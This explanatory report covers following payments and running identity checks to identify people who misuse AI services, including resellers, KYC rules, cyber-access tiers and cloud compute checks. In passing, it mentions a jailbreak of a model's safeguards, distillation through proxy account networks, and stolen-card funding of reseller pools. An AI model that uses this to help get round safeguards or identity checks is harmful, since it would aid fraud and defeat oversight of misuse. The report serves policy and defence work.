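# Following Payments to Identify and Deter Misuse of AI Services

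## How AI services are paid for and who can see the payer

Following payments is one way to identify people who misuse artificial intelligence (AI) and to discourage them from doing it. Providers of advanced AI models generally charge for heavy use, and anyone who pays leaves records with the AI company, a bank and the firms in between. Investigators may be able to trace those records to a person. AI companies and payment companies can also check who their customers are, or turn some of them away. These measures may deter people if they make the drawbacks of misuse outweigh its benefits.

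A *misuse actor* is a person or organisation that uses AI to cause harm or break a provider's rules, or that sells others the means to do so. The term covers a fraudster who generates phishing messages, a company that trains its own model on a rival's outputs against the rival's terms (a form of *distillation*), and the operator of a *nudify service*, a site or app that uses AI to make fake nude images of real people, typically without their consent. Some misuse involves no payment to an AI company, because anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it without an account. But the misuse actor may still have to rent a server, or may need a way to collect money for something they sell.

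Most of the methods for following payments come from banking, where anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require firms to identify customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. These rules mostly don't apply to AI companies, which often know less about who pays them than people might assume.

### One card payment, step by step

Suppose a developer wants ten dollars of credit for OpenAI's API, the interface through which software, rather than a person typing, uses a model. Customers usually pay for an API by volume. New accounts at OpenAI pay in advance, and OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* gives $5 as the smallest purchase. The company does not take prepaid cards for API credit, and it accepts only cards from banks in countries where it sells, according to OpenAI's *Why was my credit card declined?*

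Besides the developer, five firms take part. The *issuing bank* gave the developer the card. OpenAI is the merchant, and the *acquiring bank* receives card payments on its behalf. A *payment processor* handles the technical side. The *card network*, such as Visa or Mastercard, connects the two banks and sets the rules.

The developer enters the card details. According to Stripe's *How credit card transaction processing works*, these go to the processor and the acquiring bank, then to the card network, then to the issuing bank. In a step called authorisation, the issuing bank checks that the card is valid, the account is open and in good standing, and there is enough money or credit. It may also ask the cardholder to confirm the purchase with a one-time code or in a banking app. Its answer returns by the same route, and the whole process takes seconds. A declined card is only weak evidence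 of fraud, because the bank may simply block foreign purchases and OpenAI typically receives no detailed reason for the refusal.

A card authorisation can end without a payment. When a customer changes cards, OpenAI places a $5 hold on the new one and releases it within seven days, according to OpenAI's *Understanding a temporary $5 API authorization hold*.

The money moves after a payment is authorised. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a tutorial based on a meeting with Mastercard officials, describes the two remaining stages. In clearing, the merchant sends in its approved payments as a batch, and the network sorts them and passes the details to each issuing bank. In settlement, the network adds up what each bank owes and is owed, and transfers only the net sum. Nobody could pick out a single customer from these net transfers, so an investigator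 following one payment needs the authorisation and clearing records.

A cardholder who did not receive what they paid for, or does not recognise a charge, can later dispute it through the issuing bank. If the cardholder wins, the network takes the money back from the acquiring bank, a reversal called a chargeback. When a customer disputes a payment to OpenAI, the company removes credit of the same value from the account.

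Each party to a payment receives different information. In the table, the entries for the network are based on Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice*, and those for the AI company are based on Stripe's *Cards*, a technical reference for merchants.

| Party | What it learns about the payer | What it learns about the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing bank | Verified identity of the account holder, and the other purchases on the card | Merchant, date, amount |
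| Card network | Card number; generally no name or contact details | Merchant's name and location, date, amount |
| Acquiring bank | Card number and transaction details | Date and amount; it knows the AI company well, as its own client |
| Payment processor | Card details as the customer typed them | Merchant, date, amount |
| AI company | Last four digits, expiry date, issuing country, type of card, result of the address check, and a name if the customer gave one | Everything the customer does with the model |

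The issuing bank knows who the developer is but not what the developer asks the model to do. An archived version of the privacy policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists identity data, prompts, outputs and payment information among the data the company processes to provide its services. An AI company can therefore at least compare payments with use, though it lacks the bank's verified name for the developer.

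Stripe, a payment processor, gives each card a "fingerprint", a code that stays the same whenever the same card number is used. A merchant can use it to see that two customers are paying with the same card, even if they give different names and email addresses. Because the code identifies only the card number, someone with two cards has two fingerprints. Stripe (2026) describes the equivalent code for cards that receive payouts as "scoped to the merchant". If the same is true of cards that make payments, two AI companies could not compare fingerprints to find a customer whom both had banned, though Stripe itself might be able to. Stripe handles billing for Anthropic's developer platform, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms.

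### Invoices, cryptocurrency and resellers

Large customers rarely pay this way. According to OpenAI's *API billing and invoice timing*, enterprise customers are billed at the end of each month under a contract, so someone has negotiated terms and given OpenAI a company name and a contact. Many businesses reach the same models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, where model use can appear on the same bill as rented servers and storage. The cloud provider then holds the contract and the payment record, and how much the model's developer learns about the customer depends on the developer's arrangement with the provider. An investigator may therefore need the cloud provider to identify the customer and the developer to explain what the model was doing.

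A cryptocurrency payment does not go through a card network. The payer sends coins from one address to another, and a ledger records both addresses, the amount and the time, but no names. For most major cryptocurrencies, this ledger is public. Investigators can sometimes trace coins back to the exchange where the payer bought them with ordinary money, and if that exchange checks its customers' identities, it can supply the payer's name. OpenAI accepts only standard credit and debit cards for API credit, so cryptocurrency probably matters more in payments to resellers and abusive services. Anti-money-laundering duties for American issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency, are due to take effect by 18 January 2027, according to the accounting firm BDO.

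The payer is hardest to identify when the customer buys through a *reseller*, a business that sells access to another company's model. Some resellers are legitimate and disclose where they send requests. Unauthorised resellers, known as proxy services or shadow APIs, do much of their business in countries where the AI company does not sell. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the Chinese market, where customers pay the proxy in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, often at a small fraction of the official price. The proxy forwards their requests through its own accounts, so Anthropic sees the proxy's internet address and the card used to fund the account. The Chinese payment firm has the record of the customer's payment, and the proxy has the full text of every request and answer.

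These sellers are themselves hard to identify. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 shadow APIs by searching the code behind published research papers for the services' web addresses. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid company registration. Shadow APIs typically take payment into an individual's account, whereas official channels issue corporate invoices. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. The sample consists of services popular with academics, and services that cater to criminals are unlikely to be more open.

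### What banks must do and AI companies need not

*Know-your-customer* (KYC) checks establish who a business's customer is, before or during service. For US banks, brokers and some other financial firms, they are part of a larger set of duties. *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, published by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, lists four. The firm must identify its customers and verify their identity. It must do the same for the beneficial owners of companies that open accounts. It must understand what the customer wants the account for, well enough to draw up a risk profile. And it must continue to monitor the customer, report suspicious transactions and update its information when the risk calls for it.

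A *beneficial owner* is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company. Without that person's name, a bank could verify a company's papers and still not know whom it was dealing with. US rules count anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company, plus one individual who controls it. The US government loosened the rules twice in 2026. Since February, banks must check who the owners are when a company first becomes a customer and when facts cast doubt on the earlier information, but no longer every time the company opens an account, according to a summary of the order by the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office for small business. In August, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced that American companies no longer need to report their owners to the government and that FinCEN would delete what they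 had already filed. Banks must still collect the information, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* points out. The bank's file may now be one of the few places where an investigator can find the owner of an American company that buys AI services.

In transaction monitoring, a bank continually compares an account's activity with what it would expect from that customer. When something does not fit, the bank may have to file a *suspicious activity report*, a notice to the authorities about a transaction that may involve crime. One ground for a report is that a transaction has "no business or apparent lawful purpose" and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. Under the regulation reproduced by FFIEC, the council of US bank supervisors, the bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts that prompted the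 report. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* notes that the law protects banks that file, including those that voluntarily report sums below the reporting threshold.

Banks' payment monitoring probably would not detect much AI misuse on its own. A payment of a few dollars to a well-known software company looks ordinary, and any misuse would be in the prompts, which the bank never sees.

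The AI company does see them, but it has none of these four duties under US AML law. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US AML statute, contains a long list of "financial institutions", which FFIEC prints in full. The list includes casinos, pawnbrokers, travel agencies and operators of credit card systems, but not AI companies or cloud providers. Being listed does not always bring the full set of duties. An April 2026 FinCEN proposal named the sectors with AML programme rules, which include card system operators but not travel agencies. The Treasury may add businesses whose activity resembles or replaces that of a listed business, or whose cash transactions are useful to investigators. A seller of model access does not fit either description well.

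BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, outlines how the duties might carry over. Cloud providers would check the developers who rent their chips, and AI companies would check users who want dangerous capabilities. For now, AI companies choose which checks to make. Since July 2026, for example, Anthropic may ask a small subset of flagged users for government identification, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

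### Four positions of a misuse actor

Which records exist depends on where the misuse actor stands in relation to the payment.

A **direct customer** has an account with the AI company and pays for it. These customers are the easiest to trace through payments because the AI company has the card data and the prompts, the issuing bank has the customer's identity, and a court order can connect these records.

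When the payer is the **customer of a reseller**, the AI company's records describe the reseller or whoever opened the accounts for it, not the customer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The reseller and its payment firm hold the record of the real customer's payment, often in another jurisdiction.

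With **stolen access**, the misuse actor uses another person's card, account or API key (the code that lets software draw on an account). The payment records are complete but lead to the victim. They are mainly useful for revealing the theft, since the victim will sooner or later notice the bill. OpenAI allows refunds of used credit when it confirms unauthorised use. This position overlaps with the previous one because some resellers stock their pools with accounts funded with stolen cards or by abusing chargebacks, according to the software developer Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard. Qian reports the same practice but says its share of the market is difficult to verify.

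In the fourth position, a **merchant selling an abusive AI service**, such as a nudify site, receives payments rather than making them. If the merchant runs an open-weight model, no AI company has any record of it. But to take cards, the merchant needs an acquiring bank, which has a reason to look closely because it must cover any obligations the merchant fails to meet. Herbst-Murphy describes how acquirers vet merchants more or less thoroughly according to their size, type and years of trading. Acquirers may also sign merchants through chains of agents and processors, which leaves the bank further removed from the business. The vetting can fail badly. In 2013 US authorities accused 18 people of a $200 million card fraud that relied on sham merchants and bogus identities.

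### Linking, naming and consequences

*Linking* means showing that several accounts or payments belong to the same actor, without knowing who that is. *Naming* means tying an account or payment to a real person or organisation. *Attribution* means doing both and stating how confident the investigators are. Imposing a consequence is a separate step.

Payment data can help link accounts to one another. In the campaign that Anthropic traced to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, shared payment methods were among the signs that the accounts worked together. Anthropic identified specific researchers through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request, rather than through payment data.

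Payment data can help link accounts to one another without revealing who runs them, as a hypothetical case shows. An AI company notices sixty API accounts, each under a different name, that all ask for variations on the same fake parcel-delivery message. Forty-one share a card fingerprint, and the other nineteen send requests from the same servers at the same times of day. Confident that this is a single operation, the company closes all sixty accounts. When the police ask who was behind them, the company can provide the last four digits of a card, a country and a name typed at checkout. Under a court order, the issuing bank identifies the cardholder, a retired teacher who had disputed the charges a week earlier. Her card number had been stolen, so the payment trail ends with her and doesn't show who ran the accounts.

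The company in this case imposed a consequence without knowing anyone's name. Private firms can close accounts, refuse a card or end a merchant's contract quickly and without a name. Prosecution, lawsuits and financial sanctions require a name, usually involve a court or a government, and take far longer. But the quick measures can be evaded. Anthropic reports that when it bans one account in the proxy networks it has tried to shut down, another takes its place.

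## Identity checks at AI companies

An AI company learns little from a card payment about the person behind it, so it may ask the customer directly. OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers for a government identity document and sometimes a live photograph, usually when the customer wants a more powerful model or the account looks suspicious.

### OpenAI's checks on organisations

OpenAI began checking identities in April 2025 with a process called Verified Organization, which gave API customers access to its more advanced models. Someone at the organisation had to show a government identity document from a country where OpenAI offers its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Despite the process's name, the document identified a person and gave little information about the organisation.

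By October 2026 OpenAI also had a business check. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, customers may need to pass the business check, the identity check or both, depending on what they want to use. The business check requires the organisation's legal name and address as officially recorded. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number, company documents and proof that the applicant can act for the organisation. It may compare these details with official registers and screen the company for risk. The published requirements don't mention beneficial owners, whom a US bank would have to identify, so a front company with genuine papers might pass.

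OpenAI's identity check requires an original physical document, such as a passport, driving licence or residence permit, and may also require a selfie to compare with it. OpenAI doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or digital licences. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. This rule could hamper large account networks. To verify every account in a network of 20,000, like the proxy network Anthropic described, the operator would need documents from 20,000 people. But customers who fail the check keep their existing access, so the operator could keep using the models that OpenAI offers to unverified accounts.

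OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for identification too. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the check is to confirm that users are eligible to use the service, and that no exceptions are allowed.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's most demanding checks are for people who want help with computer security. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that relaxes some of its models' restrictions for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains the programme using requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or an attacker who wants to break into it. Refusing the request obstructs the programmer, but answering it may help the attacker. Checking the customer's identity gives OpenAI some evidence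 of which one is asking.

Individual applicants go through a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and a review of other signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona, an outside company, runs the process. Larger organisations may deal with OpenAI directly instead.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has several levels. The table shows them as OpenAI described them at the end of November 2026.

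| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Normal safeguards, which allow secure coding and much routine defensive work |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, businesses and governments | Fewer refusals on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but generally not on the newest |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses; individuals only by exception | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
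| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | A newer specialised model, which API customers can reach only from listed internet addresses |

A commercial contract does not guarantee that a customer will be approved. Approved customers may not resell access or connect it to a product for outside users. Security firms in a separate partner scheme can use the restricted models on behalf of clients, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* specifies that the clients get no direct access.

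The difference between Blue and Red is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the company's models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them with normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 percent. So for the riskiest work, an individual gains almost nothing by submitting a passport, and the approval of the organisation matters far more. The test measured only how permissive the models are, not whether OpenAI approves the right people.

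A thief who takes over an account after its owner's identity has been checked also gains the account's privileges. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security and sign in with a physical security key, a small device whose secret code cannot be copied. The key makes a verified account harder to steal, but it doesn't stop verified members from misusing their own accounts.

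OpenAI moved the deadline for enabling Advanced Account Security more than once. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) told individuals who used the most capable and permissive models to enable the setting from 1 June. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. In August, OpenAI announced that every individual account in Daybreak would need a hardware key from 1 September, and it repeated that date in its support pages on 20 August. By late November, OpenAI gave 1 October 2026 as the deadline for existing individual users. The October date is the current one, and reports that give September reflect the earlier plan. A member who switches the protection off can lose access and must then verify their identity again.

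On the same support pages, OpenAI admitted that it had found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and told their holders to reapply. It did not say how many accounts were affected or what the fault was. The need to verify people again suggests that some had gained access without a proper check.

### Anthropic's checks through Persona

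Anthropic also asks some users who are not security specialists for identity documents. Its *Identity verification on Claude*, as of June 2026, lists three occasions for a request: when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety and compliance measures. The company does not publish the exact triggers, so honest users can't predict when they will be asked, but the checks are also harder for people who misuse the service to evade.

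For Anthropic's identity check, the user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept scans, photocopies, photos of photos, or digital IDs such as mobile driving licences. It also rejects temporary paper documents and non-government ID, such as student or bank cards.

Persona collects and holds the images for Anthropic, as it does for OpenAI's individual security applicants. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but do not copy the images to the company's own systems. Persona may use the data to run the checks and to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic promises not to train its models on the data or share it for marketing, but it will respond to valid legal demands.

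An investigator with a court order may be able to get a name without going through the bank. A stolen card leads only to its victim. An identity document matched to a live face would be more likely to lead to someone involved in the scheme, though that could be a person who lent or sold their identity.

Even after a user passes the check, Anthropic may ban them for breaking its rules, being under 18 or opening the account in a country it doesn't serve. It offers several attempts at verification and a form for people who still can't pass. OpenAI sometimes allows another attempt, but its support staff cannot override a refusal or explain it.

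Anthropic has a separate Cyber Verification Program for computer security work. By October 2026, the program had grown from one level of access to three. Organisations that use Anthropic's API or enterprise plan can apply for any of them, while subscribers to cheaper plans can apply for one called Defense Access, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*. Everyone else can use the general models to review code or look for flaws in their own software. If users don't have approval, automated filters may interrupt work such as analysing malware or testing whether an attack works, according to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

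In April 2025 Google also offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, only to selected organisations, professionals and non-profit groups that applied for it.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic includes results in its descriptions of these checks, such as the number of people checked or refused, the share of lawful users who failed, or the number of misuse actors exposed. In April 2026, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Without figures on misuse among verified and unverified customers, outsiders can't judge whether the checks work.

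### Whom to check

An AI company can check every customer, only those who arouse suspicion, or only those who want risky capabilities.

China comes closest to requiring checks on everyone. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since 10 January 2023, cover services that use AI to generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number, an identity card number or a company's registration code. They may not let unverified users publish content through the service. Chinese telephone companies register numbers to real people, so a phone number is often enough to find a user's name without a passport photo.

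No public study appears to have measured whether the rule reduced misuse. Its effect would be hard to isolate because China introduced further rules for generative AI in August 2023, seven months later. The rule also does not give Anthropic the names of the Chinese customers who reach Claude through the proxies that Qian described, and it does not help identify people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

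The main advantage of checking everyone is that the company already has a customer's name when it discovers misuse, which may be weeks later, when the customer has no reason to cooperate. Banned customers would also find it harder to return with a new email address. But millions of people with no bad intentions would have to hand over documents that could later leak, and anyone without an accepted document would lose access. Even a perfect check would identify a person but reveal little about what they plan to do.

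A company that checks customers' identities only when it suspects misuse spares most of them the check, but it has to notice the misuse first. A flagged customer can then abandon the account without giving a name, and continue the misuse if they have another account ready. The company will also check innocent people whose work resembles misuse.

Limiting checks to risky capabilities puts the burden on people who get something in return. A security researcher may accept an ID check and a hardware key if the model stops refusing legitimate work. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a version of this idea called "differential access", which gives defenders priority for AI computer security tools at every level of risk. Developers would promote wide access to lower-risk capabilities. They would manage access to more dangerous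 ones or deny it by default, with exceptions for trusted defenders. The aim is to give defenders time to prepare before attackers obtain similar tools.

OpenAI makes much the same argument. It expects many models with strong security capabilities to become widely available, including open-weight ones, and wants defenders to have its best models first. If it is right, the checks will achieve less, because an attacker whom OpenAI turns away may soon find a substitute. The checks also miss much misuse because it needs no special capability. A fraudster can write convincing phishing messages with an ordinary model and never face a check reserved for advanced security work.

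The companies mix these approaches. Anthropic checks some users on suspicion and others because of what they want to do, while OpenAI relies more on which capability a user wants to access. For most kinds of misuse, this mixture seems more sensible than checking every user's documents, because little is known about the benefits of universal checks. The case for checking everyone who wants access is much stronger for a few very dangerous capabilities.

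### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to separate its customers by nationality, and the company could not do it.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only programme for defensive security. About 200 firms had this access, according to The Next Web (2026).

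Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify doing so.

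The 12 June order used export controls, which require a government licence before some goods and technology can go to foreign countries or foreign people. Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national from the models, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

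That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut the models down because the order took effect immediately and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sued the government.

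On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable became available again on 1 July. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

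The episode supports one argument for knowing customers in advance. If Anthropic had reliably known its users' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans and cut off far fewer people. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to establish users' nationality. In August the US *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) criticised the government's process and transparency, and repeated that Anthropic had been unable to check nationality in real time.

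But the usual customer checks would not have shown users' citizenship. A payment record shows which country issued the card, and a foreign engineer living in California may well have an American card. An ID check helps only if the document shows citizenship, and the driving licences Anthropic accepts generally do not. Business customers are harder still to check, because verifying a company does not establish the nationality of each employee who uses its account. To comply without shutting everyone out, Anthropic would have needed to collect citizenship information from every user, including those who use Claude through an employer.

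When the government began restoring access, it moved away from nationality and based its decisions on whether it trusted the organisation. Its letter of 26 June covered the listed institutions and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor also reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. To settle that kind of concern, an investigator would need to look at who owns the company and whom it does business with, rather than at passports. This is closer to what banks do when they look for beneficial owners.

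AI companies may also need to start collecting nationality. For years the Commerce Department had held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. The order to Anthropic treated API access as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the approach novel and noted that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department explicit power to control remote access. If the new reading stands, any company that sells a controlled model over the internet will need to know whether its users are foreign. News of Anthropic's ID checks spread ten days after the order, as PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) shows, but the company said the checks were meant to prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations in general.

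The episode is weak evidence about catching people who misuse AI services. It began when researchers at a partner company, whose identity nobody doubted, found a flaw in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls without requiring Anthropic to identify Fable's users. Anthropic also found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software vulnerabilities, so foreign users cut off from Fable could have done the same work elsewhere.

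## Customer checks for rented computing power

Someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can still download an open-weight model. The larger models need more processing power, or *compute*, than most people own, so the user may have to rent it from a cloud provider. The payment then goes to that provider rather than to an AI company. Renting out servers, storage and chips on which customers run their own software is called *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS).

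A cloud provider sees less of its customers' activity than an AI company does. It knows who opened the account, how they pay, and how many chips they use and for how long, but it generally does not inspect their software or data. Some proposals for checking these customers therefore start from the amount of compute they use, which the provider already has to measure for billing.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

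*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud providers to run bank-style checks on their largest AI customers. At the time, US law did not require providers to verify who was renting their advanced chips, so Chinese organisations that could not legally buy those chips could use them over the internet.

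Egan and Heim preferred checks to a ban on Chinese customers. A provider keeps the chips it rents out, so it can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut them off at any time. By contrast, the US government can't recall an exported chip or control its use, and a buyer can pool chips from many small purchases. Under a ban, American providers might also lose business while China developed its own chips or found other suppliers.

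The checks would apply above a threshold, measured in the total number of calculations that a customer's chips perform. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. By one estimate GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so a company training a model that large could probably afford to comply with the checks. The government would review the threshold regularly with the industry, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

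A company above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider would also collect the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. It would check what it could against official registers, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would then watch for unexpected use, such as chips that seemed to be training a new model when the customer had planned to run a finished one. It would record every approval and refusal.

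Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would have to report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. The profile might include companies on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods. It might also include customers who have strong ties to a country of concern or who request far more compute than the leading models need. Money from an unclear source is another possible warning sign. A provider could ask the customer where its capital came from and withdraw access if it got no answer.

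Egan and Heim recommended substantial fines for cloud providers that deliberately violate the rules, and suggested paying employees who expose the violations. They based this on the history of the Bank Secrecy Act. US regulators did not enforce the Act's reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, and also to more evasion by customers.

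### Measuring compute from the bill

Cloud providers charge for advanced chips by the hour, so billing records show how many chip-hours each customer has used. To convert these into a number of calculations, or operations, the provider multiplies four quantities:

operations = peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend some time waiting for data or for one another.

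Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and averages 40 percent of that speed. Over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 operations, or about 1.04 × 10²¹, and all 1,000 perform about 1.04 × 10²⁴.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure still gives a sense of scale. The customer with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach it. The table applies the same assumptions to other 30-day rentals.

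| Chips rented | Chip-hours on the bill | Operations | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5,760 | 8.3 × 10²¹ | 0.008% |
| 1,000 | 720,000 | 1.04 × 10²⁴ | 1% |
| 10,000 | 7.2 million | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 10% |
| 96,500 | 69.5 million | 10²⁶ | 100% |

The bill does not show utilisation, so the provider has to estimate it. The provider can calculate an upper limit by assuming that the chips ran at full speed. For 1,000 chips, this limit is 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, under 3 percent of the threshold, so the provider needs no better estimate. Utilisation matters only for customers who come close to the threshold.

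The total also includes the experiments developers run before the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate total use at perhaps two to four times the amount that goes into the finished model, so a customer whose bill implies 10²⁶ operations may have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that.

Egan and Heim proposed warnings when a customer reaches 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶, a customer running 20,000 of these chips would trigger the first after about 72 days and the second after about 116. The provider would then have another 29 days to finish its checks or end the customer's access.

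In practice, the provider would probably know much earlier. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below or well above the threshold, and customers usually negotiate purchases of this size with a sales team. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million, and a provider would want to know who owed it that much even if no law required it.

Billing records show how much computing a customer uses, but little about its purpose. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model, using billing information and basic data about how the hardware is working. A provider would need access to the customer's code and data to find out what data the customer trained on, or whether it tested the model for dangers. Some providers sell "confidential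 computing" services designed to make such access technically impossible.

### The 2024 proposal for foreign customers

The US government's plan to check the identity of cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, using them for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not know who their customers were. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an order that told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers. President Biden's 2023 order added to the plan checks by foreign resellers and reports on the training of large AI models.

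*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs export controls, set out a draft rule to carry out both orders. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, its identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have applied to foreign customers of any size, including those who rented a cheap virtual server or used a free trial. Ordinary access to a model through an API would probably have been exempt, because IaaS is defined as a service that lets customers run software of their choice.

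Each provider would have needed a "customer identification programme". It would have to ask every new customer, American or foreign, for a name, postal and email addresses, a telephone number, internet addresses, and the "means and source of payment". It would then verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using much the same ownership test as banks. Providers could choose their own methods as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The bureau decided not to make them verify national identity numbers because it considered this too burdensome.

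Providers would have kept the records for two years after a customer closed the account or last used it, which would have helped investigators who discovered an attack only after the hackers had abandoned the server. Foreign resellers would have had to run equivalent checks, and a US provider that saw evidence that a reseller was not doing so would have had 30 days to end the relationship. An investigator could then have followed a payment past the reseller to the person who used the server.

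Unlike banking law, the draft did not require cloud providers to report "red flags" about their customers. The bureau only asked for comments on whether it should. The draft would have required US providers to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks, and to include the customer's identity and source of payment. American customers would have been exempt, but Heim and colleagues argued for including those who used compute on the scale of the leading AI developers, since safety risks could also arise in the United States.

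Under the rule, providers would also have reported to the government each year how often they failed to verify a foreign customer. If the bureau had published the totals, the public might have had some of the kind of evidence that is missing for OpenAI's and Anthropic's checks.

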